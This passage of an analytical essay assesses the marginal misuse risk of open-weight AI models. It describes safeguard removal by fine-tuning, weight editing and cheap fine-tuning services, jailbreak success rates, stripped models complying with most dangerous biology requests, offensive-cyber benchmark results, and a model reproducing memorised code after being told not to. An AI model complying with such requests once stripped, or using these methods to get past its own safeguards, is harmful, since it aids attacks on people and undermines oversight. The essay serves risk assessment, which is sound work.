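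The argument is right that refusals don't stop serious adversaries, but that is a reason to test the model with its safeguards removed, because a test in which the model refuses doesn't show what those adversaries can do with it. The argument does count against treating the removal of safeguards as a harm in itself. In the worked example, the completely stripped new model adds only 2 points to what people could do with the stripped rival.

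Whether existing models are good enough for misuse depends on the harm. The claim that they are was made about disinformation and scams, on the grounds that the people behind these don't need state-of-the-art capabilities. Attacks on software are different, because removing Llama 2's refusals in 2023 would not have given anyone GLM-5.3's ability to write working attacks on Firefox.

Their picture of the casual user is also out of date. Gomes (2026) observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now let people run compressed open models on consumer hardware. A person can use these programs to run a model whose safeguards someone else has removed, without knowing how to remove them.

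Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a different objection, that closed models have the same weakness wherever the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. He cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack also worked on the open-weight Llama 2. Gomes concludes that restricting the release of weights addresses only one way of obtaining a model without its safeguards.

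If customers can remove a closed model's safeguards through its fine-tuning service, the assessor should compare the new open model with the closed model in that form, as the fourth step set out by Kapoor and colleagues implies. The experiment used old models, though, so the assessment should depend on what the service allows now.

Even if customers can remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, the altered model cannot spread as far as an altered open model, mainly because it stays on the provider's servers. A customer might share access for a while but cannot post a copy for others to keep. The provider can also inspect the training data a customer submits, although Casper and colleagues describe detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem.

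Gomes also argues that restriction pushes people towards unsupervised channels. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both are examples of people getting round restrictions, but neither measures what would-be criminals do when a developer withholds a model's weights. He is still right that the alternative to a release is whatever people would use instead, and they usually have other options.

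Gomes' account of European rules gives another reason to make the original developer test modified versions. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes far too little computing power to qualify. People who remove refusals therefore have no duty to assess the result, so if the developer tests only the intact release, the modified version may never be assessed.

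A third objection is that worst-case tests overstate what ordinary misusers do, since most people never look for a stripped model and few could make a capability-tuned one. This is a fair criticism of applying a worst-case score to the whole population of users. Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to try the dangerous task, web search is their best alternative, and only 50 would look for a stripped copy. If the stripped model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points over web search, it adds about 10 successes, whereas applying the same gain to all 1,000 people would give 200.

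The stripped score is still the right one to use for those 50 people. For some harms they account for nearly all the risk, since one successful attack with a pathogen could matter more than thousands of failures. An assessor can answer the objection by combining the worst-case gain with an estimate of how many people would try. Using the intact score instead of the stripped one would give an estimate of zero successes and miss all 10.

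Worst-case tests can also understate the danger. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that such tests only approximate the worst case, because testers can't be sure of drawing out everything a model can do. A developer might spend a few weeks trying, but anyone with the weights can keep trying for years, using techniques invented after release. Casper and colleagues add that safeguards that survive one kind of modification can fail against another, and that testing every kind would cost too much.

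The record of misuse so far is only slightly reassuring. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, acknowledges that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models but warns against taking this as evidence of safety. I'd put it less strongly, because the record is some evidence about the models people have had for a while, though very little about a more capable one.

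### Small gains that add up

Even a correct assessment of each release can give a misleading picture of a series. Suppose the new model's developer reports a gain of 2 points over the stripped rival. A competitor then releases a model that scores 42 when stripped and also reports a gain of 2. After ten such releases, each assessed correctly under both rules, the best stripped model scores 58, which is 20 points more than the rival the series started from.

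This would be harder to detect in trials of ordinary size. With 100 people per group, each of the ten comparisons would probably show no significant difference, even though the tenth model is far more dangerous than the first comparator.

The problem is worse for open weights because the baseline can only rise. If a closed developer withdraws a dangerous model, that model stops being an alternative, and the next assessor can subtract a lower baseline score from the new model's score. An open-weight model stays available after its release, so even if the release was a mistake, any risk it adds becomes part of the baseline for every later model and makes those models look safer.

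Counting future models as alternatives would weaken the test further. Suppose two developers are each about to publish a model that scores 50 with its safeguards removed. If each uses the other's planned release as the comparator, both find a gain of zero and can publish, even though the best model available beforehand scored 38. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical comparators, which are useful for comparing ways of releasing the same model. A rival's expected release should not count as an alternative until it has happened.

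One remedy is for every assessor to use the same comparator, the tools available before the first of the ten releases. The reported gains would then be 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. This would describe the trend correctly, but it would attribute to the tenth developer 18 points that earlier releases had added.

The 2024 framework can be read as taking the fixed approach. Its second and third steps concern the risk and defences that would exist without open models, so an older open model would not count as an alternative. In the worked example, with web search as the best remaining tool, open models together would add 20 points after the new release (40 − 20) and 38 points after the tenth (58 − 20). The rule about stripping the comparator applies when measuring what one more release adds to the open models already out. A developer deciding whether to publish needs that measure, while a government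 setting policy on open models needs the total added by all of them. Much of the cumulative problem comes from basing policy on the effect of a single release.

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. The 2026 edition also warns about cumulative risk, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

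### An absolute limit beside the marginal one

A more direct answer to the cumulative problem is to set a level of danger at or above which nobody publishes a model's weights, however small the gain over existing models. Suppose the limit in the series above is 50 points. The first five releases score 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48. The sixth would score 50, so its weights would not be published, even though it gains only 2 points over the fifth.

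One argument for a limit is that people suffer the total harm. A city that loses its water supply to a cyberattack is no better off if the attackers could have used an earlier model with nearly the same success. A limit is also simpler to apply, because a developer needs to test only its own model. It doesn't have to find the best alternative and remove its safeguards, and it can't improve the result by choosing a weak comparator.

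Tse and colleagues combine marginal and absolute tests. They compare releases with existing tools, but also set "red lines" for outcomes they consider unacceptable and recommend suspending a release that crosses one. For malicious use, they would set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. For a full release, they want the risk to be broadly acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned copies as well as for the published model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* likewise calls for standards that set clear thresholds for open release.

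Defenders of marginal analysis can answer that a capability score does not measure harm. A limit of 15 in the worked example would forbid a model that is less useful to a criminal than web search. Kapoor and colleagues use their pathogen example to warn against the same mistake. The fifth step of their framework is to ask how defences will adapt. If laboratories that make DNA to order started checking every request for dangerous sequences, a model with the same score would cause less harm than before, but a limit set in test points wouldn't reflect that. Tse and colleagues partly accept this, since their thresholds also depend on society's resilience.

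A limit that blocks the dangers of an open release also blocks its benefits, which a capability test doesn't measure. A marginal test doesn't measure them either, but it allows the release of a model that adds benefits and no new danger.

The disagreement is sharpest over the sixth model in the series. Its developer can argue that blocking it would prevent only 2 points of added danger, because a model scoring 48 is already public. This is correct if only that developer observes the limit, and the next competitor will publish a model at 50 anyway. If every developer observes it, the limit also stops the four releases after the sixth and holds the best stripped model at 48 instead of 58. It then prevents 10 points of added danger, which no assessment of a single release would show. So the argument for an absolute limit depends heavily on whether it binds everyone who could release a comparable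 model.

Once a model that exceeds the limit without its safeguards is public, refusing to release another at the same level achieves very little. Tse and colleagues say that if a model turns out to belong in their red category after its release, the response has to move to the surrounding ecosystem. A limit therefore has to be in place before the first open model reaches it, when there is least evidence about how much harm such a model would do. This conflicts with the position of Kapoor and colleagues, who advise policymakers to wait for evidence of a significant marginal risk.

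I think the marginal test is enough for common harms such as scams, and waiting for evidence is reasonable, because open models already do most of what a criminal needs and each success does limited damage. For attacks that could kill many people, the first evidence could be an attack itself, so an absolute limit is easier to justify, even if it blocks some models that would have done no harm.

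## Capability tests before and after refusals are removed

Testing a model with its refusals removed is worthwhile only if the model keeps its knowledge and skill. If removal seriously damaged these abilities, a criminal would gain little from the altered copy, and a test of the published model would be less misleading. Two studies from 2025 measured how much ability remains. One covered eleven models of very different sizes. In the other, OpenAI trained one of its own models to be dangerous.

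### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared open-weight models with and without their safeguards, using Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The researchers, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, published their code so that developers can run the same comparison. The Llama models have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and the Qwen models between 0.5 billion and 72 billion.

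The researchers removed refusals either by fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples or by editing the weights directly, without training. They also fine-tuned some copies on conversations with only safe replies, to imitate a harmless user who weakens the refusals by accident.

Ideally, a test would put realistic dangerous requests to a model and have experts grade the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They measured knowledge and willingness separately instead:

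- For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that touch on dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but are harmless in themselves. They recorded which option the model rated most likely, which gives a score even if the model would have refused to reply.
- For willingness, they wrote 1,111 open-ended questions that do ask for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, using another AI model to generate them. An automated grader then judged whether the model complied.

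Multiplying a model's accuracy on the knowledge questions by the share of dangerous requests it complies with gives a combined score for dangerous capability. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and complies with half of the requests scores 0.4.

The table shows biology results. In each pair of figures, the first is for the intact release and the second is for the copy with refusals removed. These copies were made by the direct edit, except for the largest Llama, where they were made by harmful fine-tuning. The combined scores are products of the published figures.

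| Model | Knowledge | Compliance | Combined score | Quality on harmless trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 0.01 → 0.38 | 80% → 81% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 0.00 → 0.73 | 93% → 92% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.15 → 0.81 | 97% → 98% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 97% → 92% |
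| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 0.50 → 0.60 | 87% → 82% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 0.32 → 0.73 | 93% → 93% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.18 → 0.82 | 97% → 97% |

Removing refusals barely changed what the models knew, but it raised compliance to nearly 100% in most of the larger models. Safety training had made the models refuse without changing their knowledge.

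Larger models contain more knowledge, so they are generally more dangerous once their refusals are removed. Testing the Llama models with their refusals intact would show almost none of this difference. The 405-billion-parameter model scores 0.03 and the 1-billion-parameter model scores 0.01, because both refuse nearly every request.

The safety gap broadly widens with model size, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but not at every step. With the direct edit, it falls from 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.66 for the 70-billion-parameter one, because the larger model already complied with 18% of requests before the edit. Among the Qwen models, the gap grows partly because the small ones rarely refused even before modification.

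The safety gap measures how far a test of the intact model would mislead an assessor, not how dangerous the model is. A highly capable model with no refusals would have a gap of zero. The relevant score for marginal risk from deliberate misuse is the one measured after refusals are removed.

The combined score has weaknesses. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would still score 0.25. Multiplication also assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless ones. If it is worse at the dangerous ones, the score overstates the danger, according to the paper.

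#### What removal costs in general ability

How much general ability a model loses depends on how its refusals are removed. The researchers asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model grade the answers. The direct edit changed quality by two points or less in every model except the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which lost five. Harmful fine-tuning did more damage, cutting quality from 93% to 70% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, though only from 97% to 92% in the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger, more capable models tended to lose less.

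Multiple-choice scores did not show this damage. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama still got 73% on the biology questions, the same as before fine-tuning. An assessor who relied on that test alone would overrate a copy whose written answers had become noticeably worse.

Removing refusals worked better on some models than on others. The direct edit failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the researchers could not make a good edited copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Fine-tuning that Llama model required a separate set-up with eight high-end processors, which most individuals could not afford but which would be a modest expense for a company or a well-funded group.

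Accidental removal of refusals was nearly as effective as deliberate removal in some models. After fine-tuning on 1,000 conversations with only safe replies, many of them refusals, the 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 86% of the dangerous biology requests, up from none. The 405-billion-parameter model went from 3% to 77%. The clinic imagined in the previous section could therefore end up with a model that answers most such requests.

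#### From the safety gap to marginal risk

The toolkit compares each model only with itself, so it cannot measure marginal risk by itself, but the figures in the table allow a rough calculation. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, three months after Qwen 2.5. If an assessor had compared the stripped 70-billion-parameter Llama with the intact 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the gain would have been 0.81 − 0.18 = 0.63. But the comparator should be stripped too, and the stripped Qwen scores 0.82, so Llama shows no gain.

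The study covers only two model families, whose safeguards were not designed to resist removal. Its main result is still hard to dismiss, because it holds at nearly every model size and with two unrelated methods.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals adds no new skill, so the toolkit does not show what a determined group could do by training the model further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. All five authors worked at OpenAI, and the results contributed to its decision to release the models.

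The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure US dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't train a comparable model from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on a finished one. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

Researchers made two kinds of modified model. For the refusal-stripped version, they removed refusals through further training that rewarded compliance. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the capability-tuned version, they also trained the model to be better at biology or hacking.

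#### Biology

The researchers trained the model to use a web browser while working through biology problems. They combined public and internal datasets with a synthetic set on finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model had been furthest behind experts in early tests. They note that assembling some of this data probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

They then ran four tests and compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three competing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

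| Test | What it asks for | Expert reference | Result for the tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers about know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | The mistake in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open rivals within the margin of error |
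| TroubleshootingBench | Explanations of what went wrong in 52 unpublished protocols | 12 scientists with PhDs | Below o3, clearly above the open rivals |

The published gpt-oss scored 0 on Gryphon Free Response because it always refused, and the test awards points only for the content of a written answer. With its refusals removed, the model exceeded the expert score. The original score would therefore have seriously underestimated what a criminal could get from the weights.

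The other three tests consist of harmless questions about laboratory work. The published model usually answered them, so refusals hid very little of its capability. On TroubleshootingBench, even the published model did significantly better than its rivals.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. Additional biology training seems to have mattered less, and the tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker who trained the model on that material might improve its biology capability more than this study did.

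SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests on subjects such as virology and work with dangerous pathogens. On average, the tuned gpt-oss matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

#### Cybersecurity

Tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. On the professional-level challenges, which they kept for testing, the tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the cyber tests. On five simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

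Anti-refusal training and browsing had helped most in biology, but neither helped much with cyber tasks. The published gpt-oss never refused a cyber task, so anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to uncover. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time.

More general problems held the model back. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on similar long tasks before release, so a little more practice on hacking puzzles was unlikely to fix these habits. The researchers also tried imitating successful solutions from a stronger model and picking the best of several proposed next steps. None of their alternatives added more than four percentage points.

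An attacker can also keep retrying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably get caught first.

### Which way the comparisons are biased

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added only a small marginal risk. That conclusion rests on two comparisons, and their biases run in opposite directions.

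The comparison with open-weight rivals makes gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking. An attacker with millions of dollars could have fine-tuned any of those instead, so a fair comparison would require fine-tuning them too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate the rivals' worst-case abilities.

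Refusals explain little of this bias. Only one of the biology tests, Gryphon Free Response, often triggered them, and the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get the rivals to answer it. The bias came mainly from gpt-oss having a browser and extra training that the rivals lacked. The researchers partly corrected for the missing browser by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a product that seems to combine DeepSeek R1 with web search, but they did not correct for the missing training. If the same tuning had raised R1's scores on the SecureBio tests by five points, gpt-oss would have had no lead.

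The study also reports a comparison that avoids most of this problem. When the published gpt-oss was tested without a browser or tuning, at least one open-weight rival scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI found only a small gain over open rivals even when it favoured its own model, so that finding looks fairly secure.

The comparison with o3 can make gpt-oss look safer than it was. For biology, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" o3, an internal version that does not refuse. The researchers treated it as an upper limit on what a criminal could get from the public o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. But marginal risk should be measured against the best alternative a person actually has, and nobody outside OpenAI could use the helpful-only version. If jailbreaks recovered only part of o3's ability, subtracting the helpful-only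 version's full score would make the gain from gpt-oss look too small.

The problem is smaller in cybersecurity. The researchers used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time, so its score is close to what a customer could have got. However, OpenAI could have closed the account of a customer who was hacking people.

The helpful-only o3 is better suited to assessing absolute risk than marginal risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so the finding that the tuned gpt-oss was generally no more capable than the helpful-only o3 is evidence that gpt-oss was below it too.

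The two comparisons share some weaknesses. The training dataset was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were basic, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model than OpenAI did. The margins of error on some tests are several points wide, about as large as the leads the study reports. Wallace and colleagues also leave out how easy each model is to fine-tune and run, which matters because gpt-oss-120b is several times smaller than DeepSeek R1.

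### Newer models that refuse less

Refusals hid much of gpt-oss's capability in biology but none of its capability in cybersecurity. In several strong open-weight models released in 2026, refusals also seem to hide little or no capability.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in cybersecurity and biology. GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work with both harmless and harmful applications). The Next Web's account is second-hand, drawn from TechCrunch. If it is accurate, removing GLM-5.2's safeguards would leave its scores on those tasks about the same, so testing only the published model would give a good estimate of what the stripped version can do on them.

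GLM-5.2's refusals depend on how people phrase a request, so an attacker who leaves out the motive would rarely encounter them. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, each over as many as 300 messages.

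CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested but less often than other Chinese models. It declined some of them, so removing its refusals could still make a difference in biology. CAISI did not test any copy with the refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The newer GLM-5.3 shows the same split. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security research firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test, though the scenarios were not identical.

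Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 refuses plainly harmful requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the published version refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. When Anthropic removed the refusals, the refusal rate fell to 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash. Many attackers would not need a copy with its refusals removed, however. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

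Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, conclude that these lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. This overstates the effect of the safeguards. Better refusals would have slowed down casual users, but anyone who could obtain a copy with the refusals removed would have had the same capabilities either way. The risk from determined attackers increased because of the model's underlying capabilities.

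The size of that increase depends on which model is used for comparison. In Anthropic's browser tests, the difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance, so GLM-5.3 seems to add nothing to what Mythos Preview can do. But most criminals had no access to Mythos Preview, so their best alternative was an older open model. In a separate Anthropic test of seizing full control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while the open-weight Kimi K3 never succeeded. For someone limited to open models, GLM-5.3 therefore added an ability that Kimi K3 did not show in that test.

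This result differs greatly from the small gain OpenAI found for gpt-oss. However, it comes from one company's tests, and the rule about equal treatment still applies. Extra training might have given Kimi K3 a few successes too, which would shrink the gain.

CAISI scored the published version of Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress on the 41 Chrome flaws mentioned earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%, the last two with their outer safeguards switched off. These scores don't measure how much a well-funded group could improve Kimi K3 by tuning it for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

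The gpt-oss result gives some reason to expect a small improvement from additional hacking practice, because extensive training before release had left little for it to add. But if the newer models stall because they lack particular skills, practice could add more than if they cannot sustain a long plan, in which case it will probably add little. AISI's simulated network attack did not establish why GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro stalled.

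Hardware also limits who can run these models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives GLM-5.2's size as 750 billion parameters, and Tom's Hardware notes that running GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed at a workable level would take an enormous amount of computing power. A small criminal group might have a better chance of running the Flash version, which can also build attacks on known flaws.

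### What benchmark scores cannot show

Wallace and colleagues treat a low score on their cyber tests as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for a real attack, but they do not treat a high score as proof that it could carry one out. This approach is sensible as long as low scores reflect a lack of ability rather than refusals. On Gryphon Free Response, the same reasoning would have led an assessor to conclude that gpt-oss knew nothing useful about biological threats, when it knew enough to beat the experts.

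Beating the experts on that test means less than it sounds. The experts scored about 20% on long written answers, which an AI model graded against a list of expected points. A model that recalls many facts can do well on such a list without being able to identify which fact matters when an experiment goes wrong. On ProtocolQA, which comes closer to testing that skill, the tuned gpt-oss stayed below expert level.

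CAISI's biology compliance test measures whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous on this measure, even though the instructions would probably not help a criminal.

Some models also get right answers in ways that would not help with a new problem. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. A high score earned that way is weak evidence of how the model would do on software it has never seen. To guard against this in its own tests, OpenAI blocked websites that published solutions to the hacking puzzles, and for TroubleshootingBench it asked scientists for protocols they had used themselves that were not available online.

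Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only the model. If OpenAI's tuned gpt-oss correctly explained why an experiment had failed, it would get the same score whether it was advising a virologist or someone who lacks the skill to repeat the experiment properly.

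## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

An uplift trial scores volunteers, only some of whom can use the model, on a task that stands in for part of a harmful project. The difference between the two groups' scores is the closest available measure of counterfactual uplift, because it compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. The trial also captures things that benchmarks leave out, such as whether a beginner asks useful questions, notices a wrong answer and can act on a right one.

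### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly choose which participants get the model. If volunteers could choose, the model group might fill up with people who were already good at research, and their skill would be mistaken for the model's effect. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, though in a small trial the strongest people can still end up in one group by chance.

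The control group usually has internet access but no AI model, and the other group has both. This design measures how much the model helps compared with having no language model, so it does not measure how much one more open release would help people who can already download other models.

Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing which group each participant was in. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that very few people can complete without AI. If most of the control group succeeds, there is little room for the model to help.

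### A stripped open model without an internet-only group

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 17 participants, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant played a bioterrorist trying to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, and made openly malicious requests to two versions of Meta's open-weight, 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. One was the original release. Outside developers had trained the other to stop refusing, which cost about $200, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers.

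The intact copy refused almost every openly malicious request, while the copy stripped of its safeguards nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the stripped copy much more helpful. Nobody gathered everything on the researchers' checklist of necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. The training on virology papers made no appreciable difference, so the researchers in effect tested only the removal of refusals.

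Everyone used both copies and could also search the web, so the study had no random assignment and no internet-only group. It measured the safety gap as people experienced it, not uplift. To imitate a future model with reliable refusals, Gopal and colleagues told participants to state a malicious purpose, which made a wide gap almost certain. Someone with web search alone might have found just as much. Kapoor and colleagues accordingly found no evidence on marginal risk when they audited the study.

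Gopal and colleagues reply that they claimed a model makes information quicker to find and easier to understand, not that the information was unavailable elsewhere. This is plausible, but they would have needed an internet-only group to test it.

### Attack plans and written answers

Two trials published in January 2024 had internet-only groups. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team wrote a plan for a biological attack. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams each had the internet and a different language model. Both models had their safeguards on, and the report doesn't name them.

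Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 on whether the biology would work and on whether the attackers could carry it out. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, because a plan fails if either part fails. A plan that scored 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5.

Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to use.

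Refusals probably explain part of this result. One model refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. But refusals can't explain all of it, because the other model was more forthcoming and its teams scored no better. Those teams spent time checking its answers and getting round its safeguards. Mouton and colleagues say they did not examine fine-tuned models or models without guardrails.

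Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than the models. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two had little experience with either biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. A team skilled at jailbreaking came first, apparently because it read academic papers carefully, judging by its chat logs. The experts did not discuss this team's plan as a group, and that discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

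OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each half, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. They answered five written tasks, one for each stage of creating and releasing a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody would learn a complete route to any one weapon. Specialists at the company Gryphon Scientific marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

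The students used the ordinary GPT-4, while the biologists used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.25 points for students and 0.88 for biologists. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI notes that the gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

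The biologists' result is useful because it measures a model that doesn't refuse against the internet. But it can't show how much the absence of refusals contributed, because the biologists and students differed in both expertise and the model they used. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to give some biologists the ordinary model and some students the research version. A keyword search found a refusal or a technical error in only about 10% of the students' conversations, compared with about 1% of the biologists'.

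### Results on a screen and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 gave novices closed models from mid-2025 and got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Participants given models could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

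Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets, without AI and with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. Although the models' safeguards were on, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

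Ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without a model from task to task instead of being randomly assigned, and some participants had experience testing language models. These design weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

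*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a working laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 had access only to the internet, and the other 77 also had access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off.

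The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of making a virus. Staff told them the goal of each task but not the method, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors worked on batches that mixed samples from both groups, so they couldn't tell which came from participants with access to models.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Other measures slightly favored the model group. On the core task that novices found easiest, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, about six days sooner than the 55.3% of the internet group who did. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the model group.

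After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a moderate reduction in success and a large increase.

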